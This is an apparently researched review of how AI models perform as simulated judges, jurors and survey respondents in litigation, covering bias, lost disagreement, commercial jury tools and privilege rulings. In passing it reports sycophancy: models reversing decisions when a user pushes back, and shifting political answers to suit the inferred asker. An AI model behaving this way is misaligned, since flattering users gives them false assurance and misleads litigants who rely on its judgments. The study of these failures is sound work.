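The simulated judges' decisions depended partly on legal substance. Suttle and Lillis had the same model argue against itself and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight tests, though usually by a small margin. Factors unrelated to the law also affected decisions. Swapping the order in which the two sides appeared changed the decision in 11% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% for a small version of GPT-5.

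The judge models also differed in which submissions they favored. Gemini 3 Pro sided with the advocate who made more arguments only 43% to 45% of the time, while the Qwen models did so 55% to 59% of the time. Submissions that opened with precedent were more likely to win with most judge models, but less likely to win with Gemini 3 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.1. Nearly all the models favored submissions whose main argument rested on the wording of the law over those that relied on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis caution that advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them, so their weaker position could explain the losses.

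Revising a brief to score well with Gemini 3 Pro would probably make it shorter, and revising it for Qwen would probably add points, but neither would show a lawyer what her judge prefers. Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates compare 180 pairs of arguments, and the two agreed on only 100, little better than chance. Both graduates, like the models, rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive, but neither ranked GPT-4o last. No real judges took part, so a preview of this kind may measure only which arguments the model favors.

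A long conversation with the model can also distort its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its earlier decision 11% of the time when it read an opposing argument in a new session, and 55% of the time when the same argument came as a reply to that decision. GPT-5.1 changed its decision slightly less often when the argument came as a reply. A lawyer who argues with a chatbot until it agrees with her may therefore learn only that it gives in when challenged.

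### Questions and rulings

The evidence that simulated judges can anticipate a judge's questions is stronger than the evidence that they can forecast a ruling. An advocate can prepare for a long list of questions, and she loses only a little time if one of them never comes up. A forecast gives her a single answer, and she may settle or drop a case because of it. Current models can find many of the issues in a case, which is enough to produce useful questions. To forecast a ruling, they would also have to weigh those issues as the judge would, and Posner and Saran's experiments suggest that they don't.

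Suttle and Lillis's data allow another rough check, using fifteen real appeals with known winners. When the large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic clearly favored a side, they favored the real winner between 36% and 55% of the time. Low scores are unsurprising because the cases were deliberately hard and the models read other models' arguments instead of the lawyers' briefs. But hard cases are also the ones in which a client would most want a forecast.

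More elaborate simulation helps only a little. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) staged 100 real Chinese civil cases with models as judge, plaintiff and defendant, and compared the resulting judgments with the real ones. In the main setup, the average score was 5.11 when the model received only the facts and 5.19 after a full trial with evidence and debate. Two other judge models improved by about a third of a point. All three scored lowest on the sums of money awarded, which a litigant weighing a settlement most needs to know. Kimi K2.5, the judge in the main setup, also assigned the scores.

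Researchers have found that the number and tone of a justice's questions correlate with the eventual vote. This is because a justice who already leans one way tends to press the other side harder. Simulated questions don't support the same kind of forecast, because they reveal no such leaning and the Princeton simulators were more combative than real justices in general.

Zhang and colleagues compared the simulated questions with the real ones, but not with those a competent advocate would list on her own or colleagues would raise in an ordinary moot court. A tool that covers 60% of the issues would help a lawyer who had thought of a third of them, but might add nothing for one who had thought of nearly all.

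## Whose judgments are simulated: bias and lost disagreement

A simulated judge imitates one person, whose rulings a lawyer can look up, but a simulated panel must represent a whole public, and it can misrepresent that public even when its average answer is right. Critics use "bias" for at least four faults. A model may favor the majority's view, rely on stereotypes when answering for a group, lean toward answers that safety training rewards, or repeat attitudes that people have since given up. These faults have different causes, so fixing one may not help with another.

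### Favoring the majority view

Arbel writes that models have a "majoritarian bent" and gives two causes. Models learn to predict the next word, which favors common continuations, and developers then train them on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards whatever most raters like. Arbel sees this as partly an advantage, because the reasonable person is supposed to hold widely shared views. The same tendency hinders a lawyer who needs to find minority views.

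Suppose that 70% of the people who fit a persona would convict and 30% would acquit. A hundred faithful simulations would include about thirty acquittals, but a model that always gave the most likely answer would produce none. Most models fall in between, and further training pushes them toward always giving the most likely answer. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 freely downloadable models rate short texts on five-point scales, and measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the five options. A score of 0 means that one option gets all the probability, and 1 means an even spread. Models trained only to predict text averaged 0.92, and models also trained to follow instructions averaged 0.27.

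The user can make this worse with the randomness setting, or *temperature*. At temperature T, a model that would acquit 30% of the time at a setting of 1 acquits with probability

0.3^(1/T) / (0.3^(1/T) + 0.7^(1/T))

At 0.2, this comes to 1.4%. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* used 0.2 wherever the model allowed it, to make the verdicts more consistent.

The clearest recent measurement of lost disagreement comes from Singapore. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, gave GPT-5.4 the traits of 2,012 real survey respondents and simulated each one thirty times. On 27 questions about immigration and morals, the simulated averages were moderately close to the real ones, missing by about 0.4 standard deviations. But the simulated answers had only 23% to 24% of the real spread, and on eight questions they had no measurable spread. Essentially every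 simulated Singaporean called benefits fraud "never justifiable", or 1 on a ten-point scale, while real people averaged 2.5 and differed widely.

The 24% is probably too low. On fare evasion, for example, the simulated answers averaged 1.44. Whole-number answers with that average must have a standard deviation of about 0.5 or more, yet the published figure is 0.38. The researchers seem to have averaged each persona's thirty answers before measuring the spread, which would remove some of the disagreement. This averaging does not affect the eight unanimous questions. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* found much less loss on other questions. Its models kept 84% to 85% of the human variance, compared with 72% for a conventional statistical model. How much disagreement is lost therefore depends heavily on the questions and the method, so a lawyer cannot correct for it with a standard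 multiplier.

### Answering for a group by its stereotype

When a persona prompt names a group, the model answers with whatever its training text associates with that name, and outsiders wrote much of that text. Arbel cites a study in which simulated members of a group sometimes sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members.

Occhipinti and colleagues could measure the exaggeration because their texts came with ratings from real people of known race, sex, age and education. In one task, which rated how offensive Reddit comments were on a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the comments 0.052 above the overall average. Telling the instruction-trained models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080, about 1.5 times the real difference. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The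 models matched Black raters less well with the Black persona than with no persona.

A model without a persona isn't a neutral judge either. When given no persona, the instruction-trained models matched white raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters better than less educated ones. The Duke study of reasonable quantities found a slight tendency in the same direction. In models without instruction training, personas improved the match for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that this training causes the harm. They tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, which leaves out the leading commercial models.

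Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real American survey respondents. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The ratio was highest for GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer commercial model, whose simulated Democrats and Republicans differed from others in their own party only 41% as much as real ones did. Real people hold mixtures of views, such as supporting climate regulation while opposing new spending on veterans, but the simulated people mostly followed the party line. A lawyer who used such a panel to decide which jurors to reject would greatly overestimate how well party predicts a juror's vote.

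The evidence from mock trials is more mixed. Harrington and Stillwell report that some models were consistently worse at imitating low-income, less educated and minority jurors. In Sun and colleagues' mock sexual assault trial, both the models and the students were harsher toward white defendants.

### A lean from safety training

Companies train chatbots to be helpful and harmless, which rewards kind and cautious answers. A chatbot can keep answering this way even when it plays someone who is neither kind nor cautious. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with people on 406 survey questions about values. All 18 leaned toward the socially approved answer, and 17 leaned toward avoiding harm. The lean was small on average, but it was stronger in larger models of the same family. In four of five comparisons, it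 was also stronger after instruction training than before. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the lean but did not remove it.

The researchers then rewrote the personas to make them selfish and tolerant of harm. Three models playing these personas gave less kind answers on some subjects, but on social approval, generosity and harm avoidance they never scored below the average real person. A plaintiff's lawyer who wants to hear from a juror unmoved by a serious injury may find that no prompt produces one.

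Political lean is harder to attribute to training. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models gave left-leaning answers on three standard questionnaires when the prompt revealed nothing about the person asking. When the person seemed to be a conservative Republican, the answers shifted sharply to the right, most of all in the models that had leaned furthest left. Some of the measured lean therefore comes from models adapting their answers to the person they infer is asking. A panel prompt that mentions the law firm or the client could shift the verdicts in the same way.

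### Attitudes frozen at the training date

A model's training text ends on some date, but public opinion keeps changing after that. Arbel describes models as having a limited "half-life" and calls the growing mismatch "value drift". He adds that an old model could help recover what an earlier generation thought.

Little evidence isolates this fault. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, studied models that researchers had queried almost daily during the 2024 American election. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's favorability, typically predicting about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls. Harris became the nominee only that summer, so outdated information is a plausible cause. But versions with internet access were not consistently more accurate, and errors about Donald Trump were smaller, which suggests a political lean as well.

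The prompt for Singapore set the year as 2020, but GPT-5.4's simulated people still rated the acceptability of divorce about 6 out of 10, while real respondents rated it 4.1. The model may have drawn on later attitudes, Western attitudes or its safety training, but the ratings aren't enough to tell which.

The best test uses polls that could not have been in any model's training data. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, gave sixteen models 250 questions that pollsters had asked in October and early November 2026. They counted a model as worth r respondents if its predictions were as accurate, on average, as a poll of r random people. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on the new polls and 6 to 23 on older surveys. The comparison favors the new polls, which came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where models do better. Still,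 models seem to lose little accuracy on ordinary political questions when their training data is a few months old. The same can't be assumed for a jury pool that has just lived through a local chemical spill, because its views may have changed in a week.

### What lost disagreement does to a jury of twelve

In an invented example, jurors rate the strength of a criminal case from 0 to 10 and vote to convict at 6 or above, and their ratings roughly follow a bell curve. Real jurors' ratings average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, so about 30% would acquit. A simulated panel's ratings have the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.6, so about 5% would acquit. A lawyer who compared only the averages would miss this difference.

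If a share p of the public would acquit, the chance that twelve randomly chosen jurors include at least one such person is

1 − (1 − p)^12

| Share who would acquit | At least one among twelve | At least three among twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the public) | 98.6% | 75% |
| 5% (the simulation) | 46% | 2% |

A prosecutor who trusted the simulation would expect more than half of juries to agree on guilt before discussing the case, but only about one in seventy would. The last column matters because a lone dissenter often gives way, while three can support one another long enough to hang the jury. Real juries are not quite random, since lawyers and judges remove some jurors before trial, but jury selection could not plausibly close a gap between 75% and 2%.

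Damages raise the same problem. If five people in six would award an injured plaintiff $100,000 and the sixth would award $1.3 million, the average award is $300,000. A simulated panel whose members all say about $300,000 gets the average right, but no real person holds that view. Most juries would have only a few generous jurors and would probably agree on a figure well below $300,000. About one jury in eight, however, would have four or more. A defendant deciding whether to settle most needs to know about those juries, and the simulation doesn't show them.

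### The reasonable man

Feminist legal theorists have long made a related complaint about the law itself. They argue that the supposedly neutral "reasonable person" was in practice a "reasonable man", so courts treated men's experience as the baseline and women's reactions as departures from it. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a sexual harassment case, a federal appeals court accepted part of this argument and judged the conduct from a reasonable woman's standpoint. The philosopher Susan Dimock, whom Arbel cites, objects that even "the reasonable woman" generalizes too much.

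Arbel concedes that simulated reasonable people may well repeat the pattern. A model that favors the majority can report a view held by 60% of people as if nearly everyone held it, which makes the other 40% look unreasonable. A persona meant to correct for this can replace the missing view with a stereotype. In a harassment case, a female persona that rated every remark as more offensive than real women do would misrepresent the women it was supposed to include.

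There is weaker evidence for a male default voice than for gaps by race and education. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models without personas matched men's and women's ratings equally well, but the two groups gave nearly the same average ratings, so the test had little chance of exposing a male default.

Defenders of simulation reply that judges already simulate other people's judgments, with less information, so a model's flaws should be compared with a judge's. Arbel quotes the legal scholar Mayo Moran's remark that the reasonable person often bears "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge". He also cites an experiment in which people judging harmful acts relied more on what they would have done than on the standard of a reasonably prudent person. Critics made a similar complaint about *Scott v. Harris* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that no reasonable jury could see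 a filmed car chase as the injured driver described it.

That is the right comparison, and on polling questions it may favor the model. On Bang and colleagues' scale, a random person who assumes that everyone shares her opinion counts as one respondent, and even the weakest model counted as six. A judge who projects his own opinion probably does no better than the random person, since he is less typical. A careful judge may do better because he tries to imagine other people's answers, but nobody seems to have tested judges and models against the public on the same legal questions.

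The comparison also leaves out that judges' mistakes differ from one another, so a litigant who loses because of one judge's mistake might have won before another judge. A model repeats its mistakes in every courtroom that uses it, and switching to another model offers little protection. In Bang and colleagues' test, when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

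### Contrasting personas

One proposed check is to run the same case past personas who ought to disagree, such as a conservative landlord and a liberal renter, and see whether the result changes. This can expose a conclusion that depends on the choice of persona, but it measures real disagreement poorly because whoever writes the personas decides how much disagreement to build in. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* used jurors designed to span the political spectrum, and only 3 of its 500 cases produced a unanimous result. But each case's result pooled 960 answers across all the models and versions of the case, so these results show little about how far one model's jurors disagree.

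Trying to make simulated answers more varied mostly adds noise. In their study of party stereotypes, Bang and colleagues told the models that real people hold mixed views, wrote life stories for the personas and raised the temperature. The answers became less partisan, but with Qwen, one of the three models, personas asked the same questions twice were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people asked again ten days later. A simulated juror whose answers change at random can't stand in for one who consistently disagrees. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a related trade-off, in which prompts that predict individuals better can make the overall distribution worse.

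As a remedy, the researchers gave each persona a fixed level of interest in politics, fixed values and a few lasting departures from the party line, then adjusted the results to match real survey totals. At the same level of consistency, this method reproduced the links between people's opinions better than the alternatives on both open models and all three surveys. It still did worse than a second human sample, and it only partly helped the commercial model.

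Li and colleagues correct the model's lean with arithmetic. They ask each question twice, once with the persona and once with a neutral prompt, and divide out part of the neutral answer:

corrected probability ∝ P(answer | persona) / P(answer | neutral)^α

If a persona sides with an injured worker 80% of the time and the neutral prompt does so 70% of the time, the corrected figure is 72% with α at 0.5 and 63% with α at 1. For one Qwen model, a value near 0.5 brought all six kinds of lean close to the human level, while a value of 1 overcorrected several. The researchers could tell that 0.5 was the right strength only because they had human answers for comparison.

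The formula also shows the limit of every remedy that works through prompts. If the model gives an answer zero probability, dividing by anything leaves it at zero. A persona can bring out a view that is common in the training text but that the model rarely expresses, though it cannot supply the reasoning of people whose views hardly appear there. The model then falls back on the stereotype or the majority view. Bang and colleagues' survey results fit this account, since even the best model was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents on surveys of Africa, Latin America and other populations with less presence online.

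### Audits by group and fresh surveys

An audit that compares the model with real members of each group separately can reveal differences that don't show up in an overall score. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, personas seemed to have almost no effect on instruction-trained models overall, but splitting the results by race showed gains for white raters and losses for Black raters. Such audits need many people. The team stopped at two traits per persona because narrower groups contained too few raters, and a lawyer interested in older Hispanic homeowners would have even fewer people to compare with the model.

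A simulation can pass such an audit on every question and still miss combinations of views that real people hold. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a single profile. They measured how far the hardest-to-match real people were from their nearest simulated counterpart, and divided this by their distance to the nearest other real person. A score of 1 means that the simulation covers people as well as a second human sample would. Six models scored 1.28 to 1.37 on an American election survey. After the researchers corrected the percentages for every question to match the human ones, the scores were still 1.18 to 1.23. A simple statistical model fitted to the human answers scored 1.09. On a simulated jury panel, a juror who distrusts the police but favors long sentences could have no counterpart,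 even if the percentages for each question were right.

Fresh human answers have the best record of the three remedies. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in Bang and colleagues' polling study, was as informative as about 31 respondents on weekly American polls. Adding twelve other models raised this equivalent sample by only 1.5, while showing it the real answers to ten other questions from the same survey raised it to 45. For subgroups, such as one age bracket or party, the model was as informative as 27 members of the group on its own and 163 once the prompt included the whole public's answer. Answers from other pollsters in the same week barely helped, so the gain did not come just from more recent news.

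When people had answered the same question a few weeks earlier, the old result alone was as informative as 286 respondents, far more than any model alone. Lawsuits rarely have an earlier poll to use, and all of these gains come from opinion questions rather than verdicts. To get a similar benefit, a lawyer would have to test at least part of her own case on real people.

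## What litigants can and cannot learn from a simulated panel

Most litigants cannot pay to test their cases on a mock jury of real people. Arbel suggests that a tenant disputing a repair bill, like the one with the scratched floor, could use a simulated panel instead. This is the main argument for simulated panels, and it also depends on the claims that simulated jurors respond to arguments roughly as real people do and that a rough preview is better than none.

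### The tenant as a test case

A full mock trial can cost $50,000 or more, which is too much for a tenant fighting over a $1,800 deposit. Commercial simulation may also be too expensive for her. *The Future of Litigation Research* (Reeves and Yeykelis, 2026) puts the cost of a human mock trial at about ten times that of a simulated one, and a tenth of $50,000 is still nearly three times her deposit. She would more likely use an ordinary chatbot, which may remember her complaints about the landlord. Commercial tools make more sense for people with more at stake, such as a public defender preparing for a felony trial.

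Simulated jurors respond like real people in some ways. Models often predict which of two messages will persuade more people, but they are worse at predicting how much a message matters or how widely people disagree. Different models also give conflicting answers to some questions that trial lawyers care about, such as whether a defendant should speak, as did the commercial tools that Schweitzer and Salerno tried.

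Even with better models, a simulated jury would probably be the wrong audience for the tenant's case. Disputes over deposits usually go to small claims court, where in most states a judge or magistrate decides alone, and simulated judges have a poor record of forecasting rulings. The judge will also want evidence. If the tenant has no photographs of the floor from the day she moved in, a better-worded argument won't replace them.

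That a rough preview beats none sounds obvious, but it depends on how good her own judgment is. Suppose her hunch about which argument to lead with is right 65% of the time and the simulator is right 60% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. When the two disagree, the chance that her hunch is right is

(0.65 × 0.40) / (0.65 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.60) ≈ 0.55

If a lawyer's hunch about which argument is better has a 65% chance of being right, and a simulator's prediction has a 60% chance, she should stick with her hunch even when the two disagree. The simulator never improves her choice and only makes her more confident when it agrees with her. If she had no idea which argument was better, the simulator would help, because 60% is better than a coin toss. But if she dropped her hunch because the simulator's prediction came with percentages and a chart, she would do worse than with no preview.

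She can also get a preview by describing the dispute to a few acquaintances without revealing which side she is on, or by calling a tenants' organization.

A simulated panel may help her more if she asks it for questions instead of votes, since the simulated justices in the Princeton study were fairly good at raising issues. Twenty personas might generate questions about how old the floor was, whether she kept a dog, and whether anyone had inspected the apartment before she moved in.

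### What the products promise

Older jury software mostly profiled real people. In 2023, ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors* described companies such as Vijilent and Momus Analytics, which gathered public information about potential jurors to help lawyers decide whom to reject. Another company, Magna Legal Services, showed a summary of the case to people from the area where the court draws its jurors and used their answers to simulate damages awards.

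The newer products replace the residents with AI personas. Yeykelis runs one of the companies, Viewpoints.ai, and Reeves is a Stanford professor who studies AI simulations of people. Their software creates a hundred simulated jurors and reports a range of verdicts and a damages figure. A lawyer can ask any juror in a chat what would have changed her mind, or have several deliberate together. Reeves and Yeykelis also say that the models can judge a witness's trustworthiness from gestures and facial expressions on video, and that the personas have humanlike limits on attention and memory. They advise matching the jurors to the venue and keeping them up to date on local news.

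These features would be valuable if they worked, because the studies of simulated jurors found them missing. The article describes them but does not test any of them separately.

The software breaks down votes by age, education, gender and race, and Reeves and Yeykelis suggest using this information during jury selection. But the Constitution bars lawyers from rejecting jurors because of their race or sex, so a lawyer who used the race or gender results this way could break the law. The real differences between groups may also be much smaller than the results show, because models exaggerate them.

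*How Litigators Can Use AI to Boost Preparation for Jury Trials* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), by two lawyers at the firm Barnes & Thornburg, suggests that AI could offer many of the insights of a mock jury, but not the practice lawyers get from presenting a case live.

### One mock trial in Nashville

The best-publicized test of a commercial simulator took place on March 26, 2026, at a conference of defense lawyers in Nashville. Lawyers and an actor presented an invented case about a woman who hurt her ankle on a bar's mechanical bull and broke her leg later that evening, when a drunk customer of the same bar sideswiped the pedal-powered party vehicle she was riding. A human mock jury deliberated while the Viewpoints.ai team ran its simulated panel on the same material.

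The human jurors first split 7 to 4 for the defendant, and the most common simulated result was 7 to 5 for the defendant. Reeves and Yeykelis call this a tie between the human and simulated juries. They report that the simulation took about a hundredth of the time.

The match is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. With only eleven human jurors, a 95% interval for the share of the public that would favor the defendant runs from roughly 35% to 85%, so almost any simulator that did not predict a landslide for the plaintiff would have looked right. Twelve jurors tossing coins would split exactly 7 to 5 for the defendant 19% of the time, compared with 23% of the simulator's juries.

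The company formed 10,000 juries, but it drew all of them from the same hundred simulated people. If 58 of the hundred favored the defendant, about 24% of randomly drawn twelve-person juries would split 7 to 5 for the defendant. The 10,000 juries therefore seem to add no information beyond the hundred votes. A 7 to 5 split is not a verdict in most American courts, so real jurors would have had to keep deliberating.

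The human jurors, when pressed to name a figure, would have awarded a little over $50,000, while the simulated jurors would have awarded $200,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning, her claim is worth about $20,000 by the human figure (0.4 × $50,000) and $80,000 by the simulated one. Nobody knows which figure is closer to what a real jury would award, so a defendant who used the wrong one in negotiations could overpay by about $60,000 or reject a fair offer.

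The discussion afterward may have been more useful than the vote. The human jurors wanted to see surveillance video from the bar, doubted that the customer was drunk and wondered whether the vehicle's operator shared the blame. A defense lawyer could act on all three points. Reeves and Yeykelis list themes that influenced the simulated jurors, such as whether the bar's warning signs were adequate, but do not report whether those jurors raised the same points.

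The company has an interest in the result, and Reeves and Yeykelis agree that more tests are needed. A tool that picked the right side 70% of the time would need roughly forty such trials to show reliably that it was better than a coin toss.

### How well human consultants do

A party with money can hire a jury consultant, so simulators should be compared with consultants as well as with perfect prediction. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, January 2026) tested three consultants. Mock jurors recruited online filled in a questionnaire about their backgrounds and attitudes, read a summary of a wrongful-termination case and gave a verdict. The consultants saw the questionnaires and the case, and marked each juror as leaning toward the plaintiff or the defendant.

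By majority vote, the consultants were right about 69.3% of 137 jurors. The published error rates imply that 78 of the jurors sided with the plaintiff, so guessing "plaintiff" every time would have scored 57%, which is a fairer baseline than 50%. The consultants beat that baseline by 12 points, which is probably not luck.

Two simple statistical methods did better still. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, scored 81.8%. A nearest-neighbor method, which predicts that a juror will vote as the most similar jurors did, scored 79.6%.

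The statistical methods had learned from the verdicts of 273 other mock jurors in the same case, while the consultants apparently had no verdicts to learn from. The two therefore did not have quite the same information, although Murthy and colleagues say they did. Neither method is a language model, so the study does not directly test simulated panels. It does show how useful the answers of 273 real people are, and the tenant has no such answers.

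The random forest predicted votes just as accurately without race and gender. Nearly all of its accuracy came from attitudes, such as beliefs about fairness at work. Panels built from census traits therefore leave out the information that predicted votes best.

The study covers one case, and its lead author may have had a commercial interest in the subject. ABA Journal named an Ashwin Murthy, an AI engineer in California, as the founder of Jurypicks, a startup developing jury-selection software. He appears to be the study's lead author, though the paper declares no conflicts of interest.

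### Tuning an argument to the simulator

Simulated panels are cheap enough that a lawyer can test a hundred versions of a closing argument and keep the one that scores highest. That version will usually be one the model rates higher than real judges or jurors would.

A wording's simulated score is its real persuasiveness plus the model's error about that wording. In an invented example, real persuasiveness varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the model's error varies with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the two are unrelated and roughly follow bell curves, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is

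3² / (3² + 6²) = 1/5

| Wordings tested | Winner's expected lead over the average wording, on the simulator | Winner's expected lead with real people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 12.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 16.8 points | 3.4 points |

Testing more wordings helps a little, but the simulator score rises much faster than the real gain. Running more sessions for each wording would not change the model's error.

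A lawyer who rewrites an argument in response to simulated jurors' comments arrives even faster at wording the model misjudges. For example, a defense lawyer who had used Claude Sonnet 4 to find a harmless way to disguise her client's name in a co-defendant's confession might have accepted a blank space or "the other person". In the study of such confessions, the model's responses showed almost no harm from either, but human mock jurors' responses showed harm from both.

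Testing the winning wording on a second model catches some of these mistakes, but models share many of their errors. Testing it on real people is better, although a small group will reveal only large problems. Reliably detecting a 20-point difference between two wordings takes about 100 people per wording, and a 10-point difference takes about 400. The tenant cannot confirm a gain of 2.5 points, but a modest online survey could show a lawyer that her favorite wording backfires.

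### Picking the favorable run

Random variation gives a hopeful lawyer another way to fool herself. Suppose each simulated juror has a 45% chance of siding with her client. A simulated jury of twelve will still give the client a majority in about 26% of runs. If the lawyer runs it five times, the chance that at least one jury favors the client is

1 − (1 − 0.26)^5 ≈ 0.78

A person running a simulated panel can bias the result without being dishonest. She may decide that the first run used the wrong model and the second described the jurors badly, then stop adjusting when the answer looks right. The remedy is to choose the model, the wording and the number of runs in advance, and to report every run to the client.

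Those records can matter if the results reach an expert witness. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a federal ruling about an expert whose team had used AI prompts to choose which documents she would review. The judge held that the other side was entitled to see the prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions. The team had not kept a complete record of them. By the same reasoning, an expert who relied on a simulated panel might have to disclose its prompts, including those behind the unfavorable runs.

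### Settling on a false forecast

Reeves and Yeykelis present settlement as one use of their software, and the two Barnes & Thornburg lawyers suggest that early testing might help a party avoid trial. Forecasts are hardest to correct when a case settles, because there is no verdict to show the client or the vendor whether the forecast was reasonable. A vendor could therefore have many satisfied customers despite a poor forecasting record.

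Forecast errors are most dangerous for someone with only one case, such as an injured person, who has no other settlements to offset them. An insurer that settles a thousand claims on a noisy but unbiased forecast will overpay on some and underpay on others, and the errors will largely cancel out.

### Repeat players and private data

Cheap simulation could leave the tenant better off than she would be with no advice, but further behind her landlord. A company with five hundred apartments argues about deposits all year and can record which arguments win. It can use those results to correct a simulator or to decide when not to trust it. In the survey research, a few real answers to related questions made the models much more informative, and the consultant study supports a similar conclusion. Even if everyone can afford the model, litigants with more money can get more of the human data that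 improves it.

Some law firms already collect data about jurors on a large scale. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a growing number of injury firms hire online mock juries of up to 1,200 people and use AI to analyze both sides' arguments. A Massachusetts defense lawyer told Rabb that opponents from the national firm Morgan & Morgan had detailed profiles of potential jurors within an hour of receiving the list. Rabb could not reach the firm for comment, and the complaint comes from insurers and their lawyers, who have reasons to blame technology for large verdicts. Still, insurers go to court often, and if they feel outmatched, a tenant has little hope of keeping up.

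### Whether the other side can read the conversation

A simulated panel leaves a record of the arguments a party tried and dropped, and of the panel's reasons for not believing her. Two American legal rules might keep that record from her opponent. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. *Work product* protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

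On February 10, 2026, two federal courts issued opposite rulings on conversations with chatbots. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges. Heppner had used Claude, without his lawyers' direction, to write roughly 31 documents on his possible defense, and later shared them with the lawyers. FBI agents seized the documents when they searched his home.

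A week later, Rakoff (2026) explained in *United States v. Heppner* why privilege did not apply. Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Claude's privacy policy allowed Anthropic to train on conversations and disclose them to others. The documents were not work product either, because Heppner had made them on his own and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. He added that if the lawyers had directed the work, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. He also warned that a client who types a lawyer's advice into a chatbot gives up the privilege covering it.

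In the Michigan case, Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a civil suit, and her opponents asked for everything about her use of AI tools. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, denied the request because the federal civil rules protect material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. A party loses that protection by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He reasoned that sharing it with ChatGPT did neither, because such programs are "tools, not persons".

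The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, pointed out that Heppner faced criminal charges, to which the civil rules do not apply, and that he had lawyers but acted apart from them. Someone without a lawyer, by contrast, is both party and advocate. Oddly, then, a client who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot on his own may have less protection than a person with no lawyer.

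Several later rulings have protected people preparing their own cases. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* reports that in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York case from June 2026, the court entirely rejected the opponents' subpoena to the AI company for a self-represented defendant's prompts and outputs. That month a Texas judge read a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations in private and ruled that such material can be work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). Charlotin's *AI Discovery* lists a similar result from New Mexico.

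These are trial-court decisions, which other judges need not follow. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* supports Rakoff's view of privilege and likens a chatbot to a conversation partner.

A lawyer should run the panel herself or direct the client's use of it in writing, with a provider whose contract bars it from keeping or sharing the material.

### Lawyers' duties

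The American Bar Association addressed such tools in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and they must check its output as carefully as the task requires. They also need the client's informed consent before entering case information into a tool that learns from what its users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

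Lawyers have a duty to check AI output, but they can't check a simulated panel's predicted verdict before trial the way they can look up a citation. The closest substitute is to find out how often the tool has been right in similar cases, and to tell the client if nobody knows.

### What an unrepresented litigant risks

The tenant has no lawyer to question a confident forecast, and no professional rule requires her to check it. Arbel warns that inexperienced litigants may trust a simulated panel too much, and that companies selling "AI jury prediction" may play down its limits. He suggests that court rules or professional standards may have to govern the use of these simulations. Professional standards would not apply to someone who uses a chatbot without a lawyer.

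Her conversations may also be less private than the recent rulings suggest. Work product protection covers preparation for a lawsuit. If she had no reason to expect a dispute when she asked a chatbot whether she had ruined the floor, that conversation might not be protected. The protection also does not cover the underlying facts. If she tells a simulated panel that she dragged a sofa across the floor, her landlord may be unable to get the transcript, but he can still ask her under oath about the sofa.

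The landlord's documents create a separate danger. In larger cases, courts often issue a *protective order*, which limits what each side may do with the other's confidential material. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a December 2026 ruling against Alan Tillman, who was representing himself in a trademark suit brought by Airbnb. He had given an AI agent linked to his ChatGPT account access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but the judge ruled that he had violated the order. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports that the court in that case barred open AI tools for all material the parties exchanged.

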